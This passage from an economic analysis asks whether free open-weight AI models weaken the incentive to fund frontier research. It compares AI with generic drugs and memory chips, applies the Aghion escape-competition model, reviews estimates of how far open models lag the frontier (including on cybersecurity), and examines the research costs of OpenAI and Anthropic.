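This is only indirect evidence about cheap copies. A safety warning damages one company's drug but doesn't fill the market with good substitutes at a tenth of the price. Buying a drug that is still in development also moves research from one owner to another without necessarily adding any. *The Effect of Patent Expiration on Pharmaceutical Firms' Research and Development Decisions* (Edwards, 2020) studied patent expiry, which is more relevant, and found that companies nearing it began testing new products and looked for licensing deals. But it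 is an undergraduate thesis, and it counts how often companies took such steps rather than how much they spent.

A type of work is the closest AI equivalent to a treatment area. Free models already translate text and answer routine customer questions well, so these tasks resemble high blood pressure, which has many good generics. Long software projects and scientific research, where customers still benefit from the best model, are more like diseases without a good treatment. If AI developers behaved like drug companies, the weaker ones would give up on the easy work and the stronger ones would concentrate on the hard work, and total research would not obviously fall.

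AI developers may find it harder than drug companies did to pay for new research once competitors match their products. Drug companies could use income from other drugs that still had years of protection, whereas a closed AI developer may see open models match its whole range within months. The developer also can't save much by abandoning easy tasks such as translation, because it trains one general-purpose model for both easy and hard tasks. Even if translation no longer earns anything, a better model for scientific research still requires a large training run.

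### Why close rivals innovate and distant followers give up

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models when competition speeds up innovation and when it discourages it. In the model, two companies make the same product, and each advance in technology lowers a company's costs by a fixed proportion. The companies are always either level or one step apart. A company that is a step ahead can undercut its rival and take the whole market, so the follower earns nothing. Level companies may keep prices high and share the profit, or undercut each other until neither earns anything. Competition is stronger when they undercut each other more.

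Suppose a company with the leading product earns $100 million a year. If competition is weak, two companies with equally good products earn $50 million each, so either would gain $50 million by pulling ahead. If competition is fierce, they earn nothing, so pulling ahead is worth $100 million. Fierce competition lowers what they earn by staying level without lowering what a leader earns, so they do more research. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.

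The follower's position is the reverse. Catching up raises its profit from zero to $50 million if competition is weak, but leaves it at zero if competition is fierce. It therefore does less research when competition is fierce, though it still does some because it has to catch up before it can take the lead. The paper calls this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw large profits as the reward that makes innovation worthwhile.

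The paper has exact formulas for both. Let π be the leader's profit and Δ the share of π that a level company gains by pulling ahead. Let *h* be the rate at which a follower catches up by copying, without doing any research. A company that wants to advance at rate *n* through research pays *n*²/2. Each level company then chooses

*n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*

and the follower chooses

*n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2π) − *h* − *n*₀.

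Stronger competition means a higher Δ, which raises *n*₀ and lowers *n*₋₁. The table shows this for π = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, with profits scaled so that the leader earns $100 million.

| | Weak competition | Moderate competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit of each level company** | $50 million | $30 million | $0 |
| **Gain from pulling ahead** | $50 million | $70 million | $100 million |
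| **Immediate gain from catching up** | $50 million | $30 million | $0 |
| **Research rate of each level company** | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| **Research rate of the follower** | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| **Share of time one company is ahead** | 58% | 66% | 73% |
| **Overall rate of advances** | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

As competition increases, the overall rate of innovation rises and then falls, which is the inverted U in the paper's subtitle. When competition is weak, the companies are level much of the time, and more competition spurs both to innovate. When competition is fierce, one company soon pulls ahead and the discouraged follower takes a long time to catch up. The industry therefore spends most of its time with one company in the lead, when more competition reduces innovation. The overall rate varies very little with these numbers, and with other numbers it can rise throughout or fall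 throughout.

Aghion and colleagues found a similar curve in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how low profit margins were and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. Patenting peaked where margins were around 5 percent. The curve was steeper in industries whose companies were technologically close to one another, as the theory predicts. They also found the curve when they used privatizations, antitrust rulings and the European single market to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. When they replaced patents with research spending, for which they had much less data, the curve had the same shape but the result was no longer statistically significant.

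The theory, read literally, predicts that an AI developer a few months ahead would do no research. The paper assumes that whenever the leader advances, the follower instantly learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step and the leader gains nothing by advancing further. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it is wrong for AI, where a developer can release a new model before others have matched its last one.

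The reasoning about profits holds without that assumption. When a free rival makes the current model nearly worthless, as in the earlier example of the developer whose margin falls from $25 to $1, having a better model ready becomes more valuable. The effect is weaker if the rival is closed and keeps prices high, because a developer that loses its lead still earns half of what it did. A leader with a short lead over free models should therefore hurry to release a new model, as long as it will cost less than it can earn before the next open release.

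The leading closed developers are also close to one another, so the escape-competition effect should apply among them too. But an open-weight developer earns little from the model itself when it catches up, so the theory predicts that it will lose interest. Open developers that keep going anyway must have other reasons or other sources of money. If they stopped, their pressure on the leader would ease.

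### Memory chips: a commodity that kept improving

Dubach expects the market for AI models to develop as the steel market did. From the 1960s, small, low-cost American mills made the lowest grade of steel, the bars that reinforce concrete. The large producers gave up that business and concentrated on better grades, but the small mills followed them into structural steel and then sheet metal, until the large producers had no better grade to retreat to. The comparison works if AI can become good enough that customers want nothing better. If customers keep wanting better models, memory chips are a closer precedent.

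DRAM is the working memory of computers and phones. Makers build it to common standards, so a computer company can usually buy from whichever supplier is cheapest. Dubach thinks AI customers can switch suppliers almost as easily, since they can often change models by editing two lines of code. Even though DRAM is so interchangeable, it has improved enormously since the 1970s. Makers keep shrinking the circuits to fit more memory on each wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut the chips, which lowers the cost per bit.

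The makers did not earn much from this progress. *Memory*, a McKinsey analysis (Bauer, Burghardt and colleagues, 2016), found that memory companies as a group created no economic value between 1996 and 2012, meaning their profits did not cover the cost of their capital. They kept investing because a company that fell behind still had to sell at the market price, but with higher costs. Most of the cost of a factory is fixed, so they ran their plants at full capacity even in slumps, which pushed prices down further. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Bailouts for Memory Makers*, DRAM prices fell more than 80 percent in about two years, to below cost. In early 2009 the German and Taiwanese governments organized rescues, and big banks did the same in South Korea.

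Companies left the DRAM market in waves. Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and several others quit during the 1985 slump, according to a history published by Cadence, which makes chip-design software. An article in CIOL, an Indian trade outlet, written while the German company Infineon still made memory, put the number of makers five years earlier at almost two dozen. In 1995 the top ten had about 80 percent of the market. IBM, Texas Instruments, Hitachi, NEC and others later left. Infineon's memory spinoff, Qimonda, filed for bankruptcy after the 2008 crisis. Japan's Elpida followed in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it. By 2013 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had more than 90 percent of the market.

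The cost of keeping up rose as the number of makers fell. Bauer and colleagues put the cost of a new factory with the most advanced chip technology at about $1.7 billion in 2001 and as much as $10 billion by the middle of the next decade. Design & Reuse's *After 43 Years, DRAM Market Finally Reaches Maturity* (2013) gives a lower figure of nearly $5 billion, but says only the three leading makers could still afford to build or upgrade plants.

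With most of their rivals gone, the three survivors became more cautious. CDRinfo (2013) reported a forecast that DRAM makers' capital spending would fall to 11.9 percent of sales that year, or about $4 billion in a $35 billion market, the lowest share on record. DRAM wafer output fell by 15 percent between 2008 and 2015, and executives told investors that they would not add capacity just to gain market share. But the companies kept shrinking their circuits, and by 2016 they were planning large new factories. Samsung was building one for $14 billion, and SK Hynix planned to spend $26 billion on two over ten years.

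DRAM is evidence against the idea that low profits make companies slow down. For decades, DRAM makers invested heavily while earning thin margins, and only those that ran out of money dropped out of the race. The companies began to hold back later, when only three were left and each could see that it would hurt itself by overbuilding. Free AI models make that kind of restraint harder because they let many companies supply a capable model.

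DRAM is also no longer cheap. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix had an operating margin of almost 80 percent (Chen, 2026, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*). AI data centers were buying memory faster than makers could supply it. *China's CXMT: 9% DRAM Share in the Third Quarter* (Park, 2026) puts the quarter's DRAM revenue at about $200 billion, up 369 percent in a year. Bits shipped rose by only about 4 percent, so nearly all the growth came from higher prices. A commodity's price falls toward its cost only when suppliers can make enough to meet demand.

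CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016, used government funding to join the other three DRAM makers and lost money for years. By the third quarter of 2026 it had 9 percent of global DRAM revenue, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The leaders left room for it by moving resources into high-bandwidth memory, the more advanced and expensive type that AI chips need. *CXMT rides AI boom to 80% operating margin* (Fan, 2026) names CXMT as one of the biggest winners from the resulting rise in the price of ordinary memory. The leaders moved a step ahead of what CXMT could make, as Alderson expects closed AI developers to do, and CXMT made a great deal of money selling the ordinary memory they had shifted away from.

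AI differs from DRAM in ways that partly offset each other. CXMT has to build a factory and manufacture every chip it sells, so a shortage can protect every memory maker's profits. A company that hosts an open-weight model needs only computing hardware. Profits on a model that others have matched should therefore be even less secure than profits on memory.

AI developers at the frontier are better placed than memory makers to charge high prices. A new generation of DRAM mostly provides the same thing at a lower cost per bit, so buyers have little reason to pay one maker more than another. As Amodei argues, a new AI model can command a high price for work that no earlier model could do. DRAM makers kept investing through years of poor returns without the prospect of such prices.

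## How far open models lag behind the frontier

The lag is the time before an open-weight model matches a new closed model. It partly determines how long the closed model's developer can charge high prices for it. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. They differ mostly because people use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

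### Measuring a lag

An open model's lag is the number of months between when a closed model first reached the same test score and when the open model was released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark tests. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

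The capability gap is the difference between the best closed and open scores on the same day. On April 20, the best closed model on the index was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap widened to 7.8 points. The lag, which is how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, had grown by only three days.

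The measured lag also depends on the date of the count, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

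Measuring the lag only on days when open models are released gives the shortest possible figures, because the lag grows between releases. Suppose each new open model arrives 64 days behind the frontier, and a new one comes out every 120 days. The lag climbs from 64 days to 184 before the next release brings it down again, and it averages 124 days. It would be accurate to report a lag of about two months at release or about four months on average.

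Open models' lag behind the frontier varies a lot, even when measured on the day they are released. By Raschka's count, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in early December 2026, was 175 days behind.

### Estimates of the overall lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that since January 2023, open models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the best closed model's score. At any given time, the best open model scored an average of 7 points below the best closed one. Both estimates were quite uncertain, with 90 percent confidence intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months for the lag and 0 to 14 points for the gap. Llama 3.1 briefly closed the gap in the summer of 2024, when it scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI reopened it that September by releasing o1-mini.

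Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. They drew many random samples from the benchmark results, recalculated the index for each sample, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

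This rule favors open models, since a model that is probably a little worse can still count as a match. When the researchers required the open model to score higher, the estimated lag rose to six months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the method had changed and four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate. Mozilla's estimate, also about four months, uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

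Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that open models are catching up faster and faster. They divide the history of language models into an era of chatbots, an era of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and an era of agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. Using benchmarks from each era, they measured how long open models took to pass the closed model that began it. The time roughly halved with each era, from about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 months for o1-preview and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5.

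The halving depends heavily on which models Cloutier and colleagues chose. DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months, as Raschka's 130 days implies. But it was 12.1 points short on the combined score they used, so they kept counting until DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025. With the original R1, the three figures would be 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, and the lag would have stopped shrinking. The last figure would also be longer if they had started the era of agents with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests and took open models six months to pass.

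Passing the first model of an era is also easier than catching the current leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with 120 days in the reasoning era and 213 days before that. A four-month lag now means being more than two releases behind, up from about half a release before the reasoning era.

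### The lag in cybersecurity

Governments pay particular attention to hacking ability, because nobody can withdraw an open model once attackers have downloaded it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put open models' lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

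The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks in which a model has to get through a whole computer network by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has only a few simulated networks.

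In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had that much earlier. The scores are from a special version of the capabilities index, which Epoch AI built in an earlier analysis from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these test how well a model can construct an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The AI Security Institute used other tests, so the two results don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

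The institute warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 soon achieved much of that jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, that the model can build complete exploits on its own. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, about five months earlier.

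### Why these estimates may be wrong

The largest known problem with benchmark comparisons is that developers can tune their models to the tests. Most benchmarks are public, so a developer can train a model on very similar questions, which raises its score more than its general ability. If open developers do this more than frontier developers do, public benchmarks will understate how far open models lag.

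A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that open models lag further behind closed ones when the test questions aren't all public. For a series of score levels on each benchmark, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach that level and the first open one. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and about eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions were at least partly private. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since, which contradicts the steady halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

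Private benchmarks may overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service, so they run the open model through another hosting company. If that company has set the model up badly, the model will score lower than it should. Testers can compare several hosts, but small faults are hard to spot. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private benchmarks, which may have raised their models' scores. The true lag on private tests could therefore be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months.

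Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models get nearly everything right, can hide real differences. If an open model and a closed model each answer 97 of a test's 100 questions correctly, they look equal, even if the closed model could solve far harder problems that the test doesn't include. Cloutier and colleagues therefore changed benchmarks from one era to the next, which fixes the saturation but makes it harder to compare lags across eras.

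The published figures also compare open models only with publicly available ones, so they miss part of the lead that Mythos gave Anthropic. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days passed before the public could use Claude Fable 5. For GPT-4, the delay between the end of training and release was 218 days. But adding these delays to the lag would overstate it, because open developers also need time to test their models and prepare them for release.

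Benchmarks don't capture everything that customers care about. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the combined test that Cloutier and colleagues used, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. Four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag on public tests of released models, but the lag in difficult real work is probably longer.

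All of these measurements also cover only leads that open models have already closed, and nobody can yet say how long Claude Fable 5.2, the public leader in December 2026, will stay ahead. Past lags are the best available guide, but an unusually large advance could take much longer to match. Cloutier and colleagues expect open developers to catch up eventually even then, since they can work out what a leader did and use distillation.

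### Why the gap can grow while the lag stays the same

If the frontier advances at a steady speed, the capability gap equals the lag multiplied by that speed:

gap = lag × speed of progress

If closed models gain 3 points a month on some index and open models are four months behind, the gap is 12 points. If progress doubles to 6 points a month and the lag stays the same, the gap grows to 24 points, which closed models would have needed eight months to gain at the old speed.

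The gap takes four months to double to 24 points. Two months after the change, it is 6 + 12 = 18 points, because the last four months include two at the old speed and two at the new one.

The formula works only if a match means an equal score. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Multiplying that rate by the four-month lag gives 4.4 points, far less than the 8-point gap the researchers measured. The six-month lag under the stricter rule gives 6.6 points, which is closer. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, so a 24-point gap does not necessarily mean twice the difference in usefulness of a 12-point gap.

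The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks where success is clearly defined.

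According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old speed in one year. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

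The doubling is a rough figure. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

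METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI systems that help with the research account for about 80 percent of the speed-up. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The table applies several of METR's figures to a four-month lag.

| Speed of progress, compared with before | Progress within a four-month lag, in months at the old speed | Lag that would keep the gap the same |
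|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 4 months |
| 1.4 times | 5.6 | 2.9 months |
| 2 times | 8 | 2 months |
| 3 times | 12 | 1.3 months |

Released models show a similar change, though it came later. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 to 159 in the eight and a half months before late April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. It then rose twice as fast, by about 2.2 points a month, to reach 174 by November 11, when *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported Claude Fable 5.2's record score. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI revises old scores as new results come in.

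Raschka's figures show that lags of similar length can correspond to different gaps in score. Claude Fable 5 scored 323 in June 2026, and Fable 5.1 scored 337 about twelve weeks later, so a twelve-week lag that summer meant a gap of roughly 14 points. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only slightly longer, but its score of 337 was 31 points below Fable 5.2's 368. A single strong release accounts for much of the difference, so a later count might show a smaller gap.

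A constant lag also means that open developers have sped up as much as the leaders. If closed models started to improve twice as fast while open models continued at the old speed, a four-month lag would grow to eight months within a year. Even if open models stayed four months behind, customers would see a wider difference between the best free model and the best paid one.

### What a short lag means for the value of leading

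The faster progress is, the more capability a customer gives up by using a model a few months behind the frontier. People who think that a short lag makes leading worthless tend to assume that this loss is small, which was more plausible when progress was slower. If the pace of progress has doubled since 2025, a free model four months behind is now as far behind in capability as one eight months behind was then, and open models would have to halve their lag to remain equally close substitutes.

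Faster progress makes a lead more valuable mainly for difficult work. An experienced programmer who checks every line of code may be happy with a free model as good as last year's best, no matter how far ahead the best models get. A company that wants an AI system to finish a long project without supervision may find even the best model inadequate, so every improvement matters to it.

A developer that is ahead of open models can still face close competition from other closed developers. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. A customer who needed a better model than the open ones could choose among three companies, and competition of this kind can hold prices down even when open models are far behind.

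A few months can still matter a lot when a model gains an important new ability. Anthropic gave selected security teams early access to Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The teams had about five months to find and fix such flaws before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. An attacker with the same head start could have exploited the flaws instead.

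A closed developer can stay a step ahead of open models, as Alderson expects, only if it keeps improving its own models. If every closed developer paused while open developers continued at the same speed, open models would catch up in about four months. The originator of a new drug has a median of 14.4 years of protected sales, so it could suspend its research for a year without letting anyone copy the drug sooner. A closed AI developer has no such protection, so a short lag gives it a strong reason not to pause.

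## What each generation costs, and who pays for the free models

A developer that can't risk pausing has to keep paying for new models. The money comes either from investors or from the margin between what customers pay and what the models cost to run. If free models push prices down to the running cost, that margin disappears. Whether this slows the race depends on how much money developers need for research and who else will provide it.

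### Where the money goes

Training compute, the computation used to develop a model, is one of an AI developer's largest costs, but it makes up less of the total than people often assume. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it has been between roughly a quarter and two-fifths. The final training run, which produces the weights the developer releases, is a much smaller part. Before it, researchers run many experiments to find out which methods and data work.

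*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Of this, $8.3 billion went on computing on AI chips and $4.6 billion on researchers' pay, mostly in stock. Another $1 billion went on data, including payments to human experts, and the remaining $1 billion on networking, offices and administration. It put the cost of inference, which is running finished models for users, at nearly $9 billion, slightly more than the cost of computing to develop new models.

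The real research bill was probably higher. The technology writer Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published these figures from the company's audited accounts:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| **Research and development** | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| **Cost of revenue** | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
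| **Sales and marketing** | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| **General and administrative** | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| **Total costs** | $12.5 billion | $34.0 billion |
| **Research as a share of total costs** | 63% | 56% |

The research figure combines computing costs with staff pay. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, which Zitron believes was mostly for training models. That would be 31 percent of total costs. The accounts have no separate line for inference either. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counts the cost of serving free users as marketing, so the marketing figure probably includes part of the inference cost.

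According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that (10 percent) went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. The final runs made up 4 percent of OpenAI's total spending that year. Published costs for a single training run, such as the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's base model, therefore leave out most of what a developer spends.

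Anthropic gave its own figures in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers. Research and development cost $9.7 billion in total, which R&D World found was more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent. If research used two-thirds of the computing, or about $6 billion, training compute was about 35 percent of Anthropic's operating costs.

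OpenAI's spending on computing has shifted toward inference. It spent about twice as much on research computing as on inference in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts the two at roughly equal in 2025. Anthropic shows no such shift. Using December 2025 projections, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, or about 60 percent on research. Research's share was probably at least as high in the first half of 2026. The difference between the companies may be partly due to OpenAI's huge number of free users, who accounted for almost half of its inference costs in 2025.

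Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing costs. In the first half of 2025, the company spent $2.01 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. A year later, it spent 55 cents. Its total spending on computing still rose over that period. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending has been quadrupling annually, while OpenAI's has been tripling.

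Anthropic spent about 60 cents of every dollar it earned in the first half of 2026 on research. If free models had driven its prices down to the cost of running its models, customers would have paid for none of that research. Prices have not fallen nearly that far. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million, or roughly 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have been responsible, but competitors with closed models cut prices too, so free models may account for only part of the $600 million.

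### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

A developer has to recover its research costs before its customers leave for a better model. Sevilla and colleagues estimated whether OpenAI managed this with GPT-5, which it launched on August 7, 2025, and replaced with GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI does not publish sales for each model, so they counted all its sales from those four months.

OpenAI's monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December. The estimate for GPT-5's four months uses an average of about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion in total. That was 47 percent of the year's revenue. Assuming the period also had 47 percent of the year's inference costs, or about $4 billion, the gross profit was $2 billion.

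The estimate of research costs covers only the period between the release of o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, on April 16 and the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in those four months. Starting the count in April leaves out work on earlier reasoning models that also helped with GPT-5. But some of the $5 billion will also help with later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 is somewhat harsh.

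On these figures, GPT-5 lost $3 billion:

$6 billion − $4 billion − $5 billion = −$3 billion

At a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover $5 billion, so GPT-5 would have had to stay ahead for six months longer than it did. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions. The 25 and 45 percent margins are the ends of the range that Sevilla and colleagues consider plausible, and the higher research cost is their estimate scaled up to match the audited accounts.

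| Assumption | Monthly gross profit | Research to recover | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | 10 months |
| Gross margin of 25% | $0.375 billion | $5 billion | 13 months |
| Gross margin of 45% | $0.675 billion | $5 billion | 7 months |
| Research costs as in the audited accounts | $0.5 billion | $6.4 billion | 13 months |

All four rows leave out pay for the people who run and sell the product, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate at $1 billion over the four months. They estimate marketing at $0.5 billion and legal, office and administrative costs at $0.2 billion. After these costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research. It also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. Unless revenue grew faster than these other costs, even a much longer lead would not have covered the cost of the research.

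OpenAI's revenue grew, and by early 2026 its gross profit was around $0.65 billion a month. At that rate it would have recovered the remaining $3 billion of GPT-5's research costs in less than five months, or about nine months after the model's launch. But by then OpenAI was selling GPT-5.2, which had its own research costs. When Sevilla and colleagues included that model up to February 2026, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and research costs to at least $7 billion. They thought the models together might break even after three more months of sales.

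If a new drug took ten months to repay its research, its maker would typically have more than 13 years of protected sales left. Real drugs usually take much longer, since sales grow slowly and the company pays for most of the trials years before the first sale. The maker can accept this because the patent gives it time to recover the money, whereas OpenAI had four months.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, another closed model, arguably surpassed GPT-5 within about three months, so GPT-5's lead would have been just as short without open models. Free models would matter more to a developer well ahead of its closed rivals. With open models about four months behind, even that developer might face a free equivalent well before it recovered its costs.

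### Why the loss need not deter investors

Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. A better model attracts customers and helps the company raise money, and the next generation may earn far more. OpenAI's revenue was tripling every year. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, in 2023. Investors kept funding it because they believed that a company with a large enough market share would eventually make money.

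They also list ways developers could become more profitable without a dramatic advance in AI. OpenAI could earn between $2 billion and $15 billion a year from advertising to its existing free users. Better algorithms keep making models cheaper to run, and business customers switch less readily than consumers. A developer can also specialize, as Anthropic has done in programming, or find a technique that others can't easily reproduce. Investors who expect AI to do most human work see possible revenue in the trillions, which would cover very large research costs even at thin margins.

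Several of these hopes would survive competition from free models. Advertising revenue, for example, depends on having many users rather than charging them for tokens. But cheap open models would make it harder to keep business customers, and would benefit from most of the same efficiency improvements.

The accounting loss also leaves out what would have happened without GPT-5. By December 2025 OpenAI's sales were running at about $20 billion a year, worth about $6 billion in gross profit. Skipping GPT-5 would have saved $5 billion but would have put much of that $6 billion at risk, because customers could have moved to Google or Anthropic. A model that never earns back its research costs can still be worth building if the developer would lose more without it.

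Anthropic also depends heavily on new models, with more than 80 percent of its revenue coming from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The company has come close to paying for its research out of current sales. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter costs included a $2 billion noncash charge for matching donations. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

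This result covers the whole company, unlike the GPT-5 calculation, and other developers may not match it. But it is evidence that a leading developer can fund very expensive research even when open models follow within months. If sales fell short, Anthropic could also draw on money from investors. It has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic has also made it difficult for itself to slow down by signing commitments worth about $895 billion over about two decades, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That averages about $45 billion a year over 20 years, though the payments may be very uneven. A developer that must pay for its computing anyway has a reason to keep using it, whether to serve customers or to train the next model, just as a memory maker has a reason to keep its factory running in a slump.

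### What a copy costs

Bringing a simple generic to market costs about 0.3 percent of the average for a new drug. The maker pays this once and can then sell the same tablet for decades.

A contribution to Linux also lasts. A programmer may spend a week fixing a fault in how the kernel reads a disk, and every later version can include the fix. Thousands of such contributions accumulate, so no sponsor has to pay for the whole system again.

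An open-weight developer has to produce a new model each time the frontier moves. It can save money by starting from published weights, its own or someone else's, but matching a much better closed model usually takes a large new training run. Training Llama 3.1 took 39.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $79 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, not counting experiments or salaries.

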